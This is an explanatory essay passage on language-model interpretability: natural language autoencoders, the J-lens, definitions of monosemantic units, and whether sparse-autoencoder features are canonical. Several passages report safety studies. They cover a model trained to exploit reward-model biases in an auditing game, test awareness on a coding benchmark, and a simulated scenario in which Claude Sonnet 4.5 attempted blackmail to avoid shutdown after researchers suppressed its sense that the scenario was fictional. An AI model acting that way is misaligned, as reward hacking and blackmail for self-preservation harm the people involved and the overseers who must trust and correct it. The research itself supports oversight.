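The researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 continued a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference between them to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

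This edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment is harder to explain that way. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, although the edit added no mention of them. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

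Anthropic's own summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), also describes an auditing game. An AI agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This training made the model behave oddly, such as by putting chocolate in every recipe, and the agent won if it found the single motivation behind the odd behaviours. Without access to the training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

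That is a large relative improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA also helped when the agent could search all of the model's training data. It didn't help when the agent could search only the pretraining text, which contained documents describing the biases, because searching that text already worked well.

### What the reconstruction score rewards

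A good reconstruction shows that the second model could recover the activation from the text, but not that the text accurately describes what the activation represents.

If the verbalizer copied out the whole passage that the original model had read, the reconstructor, which is made from the early layers of the same model, could recreate the activation almost perfectly by processing the passage again. A person reading the copy would learn nothing about which parts of the passage mattered to the model. Complete copying is impossible here because the passages are longer than the description can be, but some descriptions still quote the input.

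A good summary of the passage could have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the first-stage summaries from the text, without access to activations, and descriptions modelled on those summaries already achieved about half the final reconstruction score.

The two models could also develop a private code. In some early runs without the first stage, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. In the finished NLAs, though, the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

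But these descriptions can be false. In one example from Anthropic, an NLA's description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to an input that didn't contain it. Another description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims and found that general themes were right more often than details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

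The researchers then deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. A wrong detail can therefore still help the reconstructor, presumably because the wrong Korean chronicle suggests roughly the right kind of activation. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

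Claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to check than claims about its input, which can be compared with the text. Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated test awareness for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers couldn't directly observe whether the model suspected a test, so they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic and steered the model towards or away from representing a test. Mentions of testing generally changed in the expected direction, which makes them useful for comparing situations, although any particular mention could be invented.

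The verbalizer's descriptions can also draw on information stored in its own weights. In the auditing game, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on documents about a fictional study of reward model biases. Its descriptions sometimes named that study, and this information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the descriptions depended partly on the activation. The source may not matter to an auditor, because either one shows what the model learned, but a theory of what the activation represents needs to separate the two.

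### Words the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) designed the J-lens to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. Shone and Dunlap used it to read neurons' outputs. The J-lens doesn't need a second model to write descriptions.

A small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer at the same token and at every later token. The Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that relates the first change to the second. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average these matrices over token positions and 1,000 text passages:

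J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The method multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one context. For example, a representation of a spider might promote "eight" in a question about legs, but we wouldn't expect it to do so in most other contexts.

The J-lens has a separate vector for each vocabulary token at each layer, and in this respect it is closer to a fixed list than an NLA is. It doesn't produce sentences, so a result of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify how the three are related.

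The J-space is the set of states that can be built by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The limit matters because there are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors together can span the whole residual stream. The three arrows in *Toy Models of Superposition* show the effect of such a limit. Together they span the plane, but positive amounts of one arrow at a time reach only three rays from the centre. The point for features 1 and 2 together, (0.5, 0.87), is 0.87 away from the nearest ray, so that ray captures only a quarter of the point's squared length.

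The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, but it strongly affected the model's answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers "8". When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in its activations, it answered "6". Swaps like this changed the answer as intended on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

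These results could have occurred even if the rest of the activation mattered just as much. To test whether it did, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept. They then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts produced the intended answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainders, which contained most of the variance, did so on 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

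The J-space also affected behaviour in a simulated scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and its reasoning described the scenario as a test in 71% of them. After the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", its reasoning did so in only 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

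Other behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answer to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap.

The character count behaved similarly. When the model continued a passage with a fixed line width, the J-lens results contained no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When a question asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model uses the J-space for reporting and flexible reasoning, while more automatic processing can bypass it. A curve can therefore guide the model's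 behaviour without any number word appearing in the J-space.

Anthropic produced and self-published both the NLA and J-space papers, which mostly use its own models. There are some signs of independent support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, and the blog post *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small J-lens example on an open model.

### What lies outside the J-space

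The other 90% of an activation may still be nameable, meaning that a person could put it into words, because "verbalizable" here describes only what the model is disposed to say.

Many things outside the J-space have clear names. When the researchers compared SAE features with the J-lens vectors, at most about 15% of the features qualified as part of the J-space. The others included a feature for the variable in a loop that counts down and another for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A probe for tense also responded strongly to past-tense sentences after the researchers removed the probe's J-space part, while the word "past" ranked far down in the J-lens.

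The remaining 90% includes more than grammar and bookkeeping. When the researchers made vectors for individual concepts with ordinary one-word names, only 6–7% of the median vector's variance lay in the J-space. The rest of each vector is still connected with the concept, but the name alone doesn't explain what that part does.

The J-lens also misses some words. "Blackmail" is more than one token in the model's vocabulary, so the lens shows only the fragment "black". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues made vectors for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the model's activations just before each word would occur. This "template lens" identified "blackmail", but it sometimes skipped an intermediate step and showed the final answer too early.

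They also built an "oracle lens", in which a model learns to write several short phrases whose vectors approximately add up to the activation. In the blackmail scenario, one of these phrases was "personal leverage over him". Like an NLA, the oracle lens has one model that writes text and another that turns the text into vectors, but the researchers train the second model first and then freeze it. This keeps the two from adapting to each other's mistakes, so the researchers suspect that the oracle lens's descriptions contain less invented content than an NLA's. It explained 31% of the variance, compared with 60–80% for NLAs, though the measures were somewhat different.

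If an NLA's description makes clear that the input is a formal history of Korea, the reconstructor can fill in much of the grammar and style that usually goes with such a text. These properties contribute to the reconstruction without appearing in the description, so the higher figure for NLAs doesn't mean that they put 60–80% of an activation into words.

A model might be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it. They consider this concern speculative and don't know how much it limits NLAs.

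### Coining new words

Sentences still use existing words, which may fit a model's concepts badly. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models divide the world into different concepts and that we should coin new words to communicate about these concepts. A new word could name a concept the model already has or one of ours that we want to teach it. It should be precise but general enough to use in many contexts.

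Researchers can give a language model a new word by adding a new vector to its vocabulary. As a proof of concept, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim created one new word to control the length of a model's answers and another to make them more varied.

These examples show that a coined word can be useful for controlling a model. They are weaker evidence about whether people can learn concepts that only a model has, because people already understood length and variety. To learn an unfamiliar concept, a person would probably have to study many examples, as a chess beginner does to learn what "zugzwang" means. Coining words also brings back some of the problems of a fixed list, since somebody has to decide which of a model's concepts to name.

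## When a unit counts as having one nameable meaning

Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job depends on what counts as one job. Claims that SAE features are cleaner than neurons depend on this too. Two researchers with different feature ontologies can study the same unit on the same texts and disagree about whether it has one meaning without either making a mistake.

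### Four choices

A full feature ontology consists of:

- a choice of units
- a rule for when each unit is present, and how strongly
- a vocabulary for describing the units
- a rule for combining the descriptions of units that are present together

The word "feature" often refers to both a unit and what it stands for. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay on interpretability, separates the two into vehicle and content. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries a representation, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as dogs. A unit has one meaning when it is a single vehicle with a single content, so whether it qualifies depends on how the researcher divides up both the network and the world.

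The main proposals differ on all four choices:

| Proposal | Unit | Presence and strength | Vocabulary | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | One sign of one neuron's activation | Size of the activation, usually above a threshold | Phrases | Output vectors, scaled by the activations, add up |
| SAE features | A learned direction | Any non-zero entry in the code | Short labels | Scaled columns of the dictionary add up |
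| Curves | A curve or surface | Distance from the centre | A quantity and its scale | Points on different curves add up |
| Sentences | The whole activation | No separate rule | Ordinary language | Grammar |

Changing any of these can change whether a unit counts as having one meaning. A neuron that responds to French recipes when positive and to tax law when negative has two meanings, but its positive and negative sides have one each. The combination rule matters for a unit that fires only on red circles. This unit looks like a mixture of "red" and "circle" if the ontology describes states by combining colours with shapes, but "red circle" is a single name if the ontology has no way to combine names.

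Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has raised a harder problem, which is that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is absurd, but such roles are hard to rule out by studying neurons one at a time. Neurons' outputs add up in the residual stream, but later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so the joint effect of two neurons needn't be the sum of their separate effects. According to *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, people who expect a large enough catalogue of features to describe a model completely assume that its whole computation consists of atoms with interpretable meanings. If the plan existed only in the combination of the two neurons, a catalogue of single neurons would miss it, even if every name in it were accurate.

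### A constructed example

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample of one million. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles that of Cammarata's Titanic neuron, a real neuron that responds weakly to other voyages.

| Subject of the text | Strongest 100 firings | Other 900 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 95 | 300 | 395 |
| Other ships and voyages | 0 | 450 | 450 |
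| Neither | 5 | 150 | 155 |

A researcher who looks only at this unit's strongest firings would call it a Titanic unit, because 95% of them fit that label. This share is the label's specificity, and it drops to 39.5% over all 1,000 firings, so another researcher might call the unit polysemantic. A third might prefer the label "ships and voyages", which has a specificity of 84.5% over all firings.

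The broader label instead has low sensitivity, meaning that the unit fires on only a small share of the tokens that fit the label. If 5,000 tokens in the sample concern ships and voyages and the unit fires on 845 of them, the label's sensitivity is 17%. Someone who relied on this label would wrongly expect the unit to fire on the other 4,155. If 500 tokens concern the Titanic, the narrower label has a sensitivity of 79%.

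A better description might be "the Titanic, and sometimes other ships or voyages". The unit fires on 79% of tokens about the Titanic, 10% of tokens about other ships and voyages, and about 0.02% of all other tokens. When it fires on another ship, it always fires weakly. You could count this as two meanings, or as one meaning that applies to different degrees, as "bird" applies better to a robin than to a penguin.

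*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions a real feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection.

Researchers also have to choose whether to define strength by percentile or as a fraction of the unit's highest activation. Keeping the strongest 10% of this unit's 1,000 firings leaves 100, while keeping those with at least half the highest activation might leave 20 or 800, depending on how the activations are distributed. Cammarata thinks percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about. He would rather trust each neuron's own range and is somewhat against using one standard for all neurons. Judging each neuron by its own range might describe individual neurons better, but it gives the researcher some freedom with every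 neuron, which makes a total such as 90% harder for others to check.

Standards that use activation strength can be much stricter than they sound. Suppose the unit's strongest 100 firings have an activation of 10 and its other firings have an activation of 1. If we know only whether a token concerns the Titanic, our best guess is 2.5 for tokens that do and almost 0 for the rest. These guesses explain about 29% of the variance in the unit's activation, while guesses based on "ships and voyages" explain about 5%.

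This helps explain the low figure from 2023. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, the 1.7% that Cammarata quotes. The constructed unit would fail that standard with either simple label, but it has one obvious main meaning if only strong firings count. So the definition alone could account for some of the difference between the 2023 and 2026 figures.

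### Nanda's objection and Cammarata's answer

Nanda called the Goodfire essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" shows why someone might think so. If a chain of associations is enough for these to count as one meaning, we need to know how long the chain can be before they count as two.

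Cammarata accepts that the number of meanings a neuron has depends on what counts as one meaning, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are the same thing. In his experience, a neuron's weak activations are mostly for related things, and including them doesn't make the neuron unintelligible. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

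*I Can See Everything* recommends thinking of a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together. They probably share the neuron because the network treats them as similar. On this view, little in interpretability depends on the exact number of meanings, and why they share a neuron matters much more.

This is a reasonable answer if the question is how to study a network. When a neuron's meanings are related, knowing two of them helps a researcher guess a third, which wouldn't work for an arbitrary mixture. But the number of meanings matters for other purposes. Someone who switches off the constructed unit to remove a model's knowledge of the Titanic may also damage what it writes about ferries, even if the two topics are related. Cammarata's answer also weakens his own headline figure of 90%. If the share of neurons with one job depends so much on the definition,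 that figure can't be strong evidence that networks are clean, and the argument has to rest on his evidence about how meanings come to share a neuron.

### "A or B or C"

Any set of firings can be given a name that fits it perfectly by joining enough descriptions with "or". For example, the constructed unit fires on "the Titanic, or another ship or voyage, or one of these 155 other tokens". This name has a specificity of 100%, but its last part doesn't help predict when the unit will fire on new text.

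The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in the 1950s, using an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

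Goodman argued that we can't prefer "green" to "grue" just because "grue" is two properties joined by "or", since which word looks joined depends on the words you start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if someone examines the object before the date, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before the date, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the joined word. Goodman thought we should trust words with a record of successful predictions, which he called entrenched.

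The word "or" in a label doesn't prove that a unit in a language model has two meanings. Cammarata's neuron responded to "pr", Base64 web addresses and Bengali text, which seemed to need a three-part label, but "words with 'pr', in any encoding or language" covered all of them. How well a label predicts the unit's activity on texts that weren't used to write the label is better evidence than the label's grammar.

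Description length offers a way to penalize contrived names. The idea, known as the minimum description length principle, is to add the length of the name to the length of the list of corrections that it still needs. If a share p of n tokens makes the unit fire, it takes about n × H(p) bits to list which ones, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A good name divides the sample into groups where firings are either very common or very rare, and this makes the total small. Suppose that we choose names from a vocabulary of 32,768 words, so each word costs 15 bits. For the constructed unit, the lengths are roughly:

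| Name | Bits for the name | Bits for the firings |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 0 | 11,400 |
| "Titanic" | 15 | 7,700 |
| "Ships and voyages" | 45 | 5,500 |
| "The Titanic, and sometimes other ships or voyages" | 120 | 4,700 |

The longest of these names is the best because it saves far more bits than it adds. Each of the remaining 155 firings takes about 14 bits to specify. Adding "or kettles" to the name takes 30 bits, so it reduces the total only if kettles account for at least three of these firings and the unit rarely fails to fire on other kettles. This rules out names that list exceptions one by one.

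Judging a name by the bits it saves doesn't rule out "the Titanic or tax law" for a unit that fires regularly on both, because the name is short and saves many bits. To argue that such a unit has one meaning, you would need a single description that is shorter than the two names together and predicts the firings just as well. "V shape" is an attempt at this for the cat and car neuron. In the same essay, Cammarata recommends asking how you would describe a neuron if you couldn't use groups of nouns, so that you have to look for a property the things share.

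Goodman's problem also applies to description length, since "grue" has a shorter description than "green" in a language with a word for grue but not for green. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation manual. That amount hardly matters for a description of a million bits, but names are only a few words long, so it can easily change which of two names is shorter.

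### One spelling, two senses

This problem also arises with ordinary words such as "bank". A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both lenders and rivers has two meanings if the vocabulary contains only concepts, but one if it also includes spellings.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigated how often this makes neurons look polysemantic. They used a collection of texts in which people had marked the sense of each word, and picked 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses. Then they compared the MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pair:

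- the same word in the same sense
- the same word in different senses
- different words with the same sense
- different words with different senses

In all nine models Ait Hou and Hwa tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two senses of one word produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. In Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for two senses of one word and 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa scaled this gap by dividing it by the difference between the first and last kinds of pair. In GPT-2, the scaled gap fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so spelling matters less as the model processes the text.

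SAEs have the same problem. In each layer of GPT-2, 18–32% of the active SAE features merged the two senses of a word, meaning that a feature's average activations for the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. An SAE with four times as many features did no better. For Pythia-410M, the range was 19–36%. These percentages cover only features active on words chosen for their several senses, so they may not hold for all features.

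Ait Hou and Hwa argue that a unit that responds equally to both senses of a word like "bank" represents the word form, so researchers shouldn't count it as evidence of superposition. That is probably right for many such units, but a feature for nouns would also respond equally to both senses without representing the word "bank".

Ait Hou and Hwa's own example is a GPT-2 feature with the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form. But a feature that fires on nearly half of all inputs can't identify any particular word, so it is better evidence of a bad label than of a feature that encodes word form. The 18–32% figure counts every feature that ignores the difference between two senses,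 whatever the reason, so it shouldn't be read as the share of features that detect spelling.

The effect on counts of polysemantic neurons also seems modest so far. Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard score to account for neurons that detect word forms, and reclassified about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons the score had flagged as polysemantic. They regard that figure as a lower bound.

The difference between senses still matters for editing a model. For 53 words, the researchers removed GPT-2 neurons that responded selectively to one sense. In one case, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing the same number of neurons that did not distinguish the senses had little effect on either. A unit accurately named "the word 'bank'" is therefore no use for changing what a model knows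 about lenders without also changing what it knows about rivers.

### Five descriptions for each unit

Researchers can also give a unit several descriptions instead of a single name. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each unit five and measures how different they are. If the five are similar, the unit counts as having one meaning. To produce the descriptions, PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation. A language model turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes what the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster have in common.

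An earlier study had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include "indefinite articles" and quantities such as numbers and periods of time, and Kopf and colleagues count it as highly polysemantic. But the English word "a" developed from the word for "one", so one could also describe both groups as expressions of quantity. PRISM's descriptions make the disagreement easier to see, but they don't settle whether the neuron has a single meaning.

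To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it. They then calculated the probability that one of these texts activates the unit more than a random text does, where 0.5 is chance:

| Units | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
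| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues write that PRISM's best description scores highest for every kind of unit, but their results for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, contradict this. PRISM also has an unfair advantage over a method that gets only one attempt, because its score comes from the best of five descriptions.

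The averages are more informative about how many meanings a unit has. If a neuron had five meanings, texts written for any of the five descriptions should activate it. For the Llama neurons, the average description is barely better than chance, so many of the descriptions probably don't correspond to separate meanings. K-means returns five clusters whether or not there are five groups. When Kopf and colleagues increased the number of clusters, the best description improved but the average got worse, because k-means split coherent patterns across several clusters. PRISM can find a meaning that a single description would miss, but the number of descriptions it produces isn't a reliable count of a unit's meanings.

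### Words, phrases, rules and functions

A unit's name doesn't have to be an existing word. If it did, whether the unit counted as having one nameable meaning would depend on the researcher's language. *I Can See Everything* compares neurons such as the one for righteousness about a bargain to German compound words, which often express in one word what takes a phrase in English. The neuron is the same whether or not a language has a word for it. Cammarata says that neurons for feelings or social cues like this are some of the most common he has found, so requiring an existing word would exclude many units that people can understand.

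A name can also be a rule, as for the "pr" neuron. That rule is short, but people who can't read Base64 or Bengali need help to apply it, so a short name isn't necessarily easy to use.

Finally, a name can describe what a unit does in the computation. The texts that activate the "John" neuron in Llama have little in common, but its output always promotes the same token. A reader's comment on *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* draws a similar distinction between features found by their local statistics and features found by their impact on the entire computation.

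*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* separates five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has one meaning:

- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- It has a short description in ordinary language.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron does badly on the first criterion but well on the fourth. A unit for "the Titanic or tax law" has a short description but may have two causal roles. Scores such as the one that *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* proposes can't avoid this problem, because a single number is either based on one criterion or combines several.

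*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* defines a unit as having one meaning if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the computation and splitting it further doesn't improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The definition doesn't require a short description, so a unit such as a counter with a precise role in some procedure could have exactly one meaning that nobody can name.

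Applying these conditions to the constructed Titanic unit means examining how later layers use its 1,000 firings, rather than just the firings themselves. The unit has one variable if later neurons use its activation as a single quantity, so that strong firings promote words about the Titanic and weak ones promote the same words slightly. It has two if some neurons respond only to strong firings while others use the weak ones to predict words about ferries. Two units with identical tables of firings could differ in this way.

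Researchers still have to choose how finely to divide a unit's meaning. Splitting "Titanic" into the ship and the film helps explain why a model writes "DiCaprio" in one text and "iceberg" in another, but not why it capitalizes the name. Once a researcher has chosen a behaviour to explain, an experiment can show whether the split improves the explanation.

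## Whether there is one correct list of features

Realists about features hold that named categories belong to the model itself, so researchers who look for them in different ways should find the same ones. The alternative view is that every list of features partly reflects the researcher's choices, and that several conflicting lists describe the model equally well. Bricken and colleagues made a realist conjecture when they proposed that an unlimited dictionary would return a set of "true features". Researchers can test it by comparing dictionaries that differ in only one respect, such as size.

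### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides one feature from a smaller dictionary into several. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for Base64 text in a smaller dictionary that split into three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. A realist can accept this, because the three features could describe the same thing in more detail.

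A more serious problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on cases that a more specific feature covers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention an example from earlier work, in which a feature for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Someone who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the initial L.

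The penalty in an SAE's training objective causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation on "lion" is their sum. An SAE with a column for each direction needs two entries of 1, with a penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" column points at the sum instead, the SAE needs only one entry of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The general feature then has to stay at zero on "lion", because the specific one already includes its contribution. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the lower penalty steers training toward the one with the misleading general feature.

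Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured the effect for text that begins with the letter "a". They trained SAEs of nine sizes on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The percentages show how often a feature fired on text with each beginning:

| Dictionary size | Feature | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 96% | 88% | 99% |
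| 2,048 | "a" | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | The specific feature for each beginning | 87% | 89% | 78% |

As in the "lion" example, the column of the "ab" feature pointed partly in the "a" direction. The general feature recovered in still larger dictionaries, and it also stopped disappearing when the researchers let the small dictionaries use as many features per text as the large ones. At least in this case, absorption seems to come from allowing the SAE too few features per text, not from the model.

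### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small that had between 768 and 98,304 features.

One test of completeness, called stitching, adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If reconstruction of the activations improves, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now included twice. Features tended to help if their columns had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column in the smaller dictionary. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE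 half its size. One of them was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3.

The smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but a realist would expect a short list to leave features out, and a longer one might still be complete.

The test of atomicity is a stronger challenge to realism. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild each of the 49,152 columns of a large dictionary using about four directions from a list of 2,304. The meta-SAE split the column for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. These directions were similar to the columns of a small SAE trained on the model's activations in the usual way. As a check, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and asked to pick the feature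 from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain compounds like the "blue square" entries discussed earlier, but weaker evidence that every such entry is only a compound. The parts explain about 55% of the variance in the columns, and the check was fairly easy because the other four options were random features. Related features may also just point in similar directions, so the Einstein direction could lie partly along the science direction even if the model uses "Einstein" as a single unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

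Peng and colleagues offer the most developed realist reply. They assume that each state is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list. They prove that no other list can describe every state exactly with fewer than K entries at a time, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K. Suppose you see a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coin the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. To describe a tree on its own, you would then need a second word to remove the sidewalk, so you might as well have started with "tree" and "sidewalk". The proof also assumes that every combination of K features occurs, which is unrealistic because some features exclude each other. For example, the same letter can't be in both Arabic and Cyrillic script.

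If the theory is right, a small dictionary should contain the most common features, and larger dictionaries should contain them too. In 4,096-feature dictionaries for two embedding models, 73% and 69% of the features had a close match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the overlap was typically about 1%.

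These figures support realism more than the examples of splitting would suggest. But 70% of 4,096 is only about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. The experiment shows that many common features are stable but provides little evidence about the rest. It is also unclear how far results for embedding models apply to the layers of a model that generates text.

### The same data with a different random seed

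Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which the researcher can vary while keeping everything else the same. Paulo and Belrose did this with two SAEs of 32,768 features each for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs twice, once by their directions in the encoder and once by their columns in the dictionary, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

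Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their features. For larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One responded to "the" and other words common in legal language, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Shared features had better descriptions on average. Still, a researcher who trains only one SAE will miss some features that are easy to name.

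Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs that penalize the total size of the code agreed more than TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of non-zero entries. Earlier studies of small SAEs with this penalty had found over 90% agreement. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. The 30% figure therefore partly reflects the training method and doesn't measure the share of features that are real.

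More data also brings the lists closer together. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on limited data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already nearly as good as the reference at 5 million tokens, so an SAE can rebuild activations well even when its list has almost nothing in common with another SAE's. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, more data would eventually make the lists agree. One condition is that there is a single best list. If several lists are equally good, more data may not help.

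Ghosh and colleagues summarise work by Gerasimov and others, who found that unstable features, those without a partner in another SAE, lie in small subspaces that recur from one SAE to the next. The SAEs then differ mostly in how they divide each subspace. This could easily happen with a curve such as the one for the number of characters in a line.

### Features that turn out to be neurons

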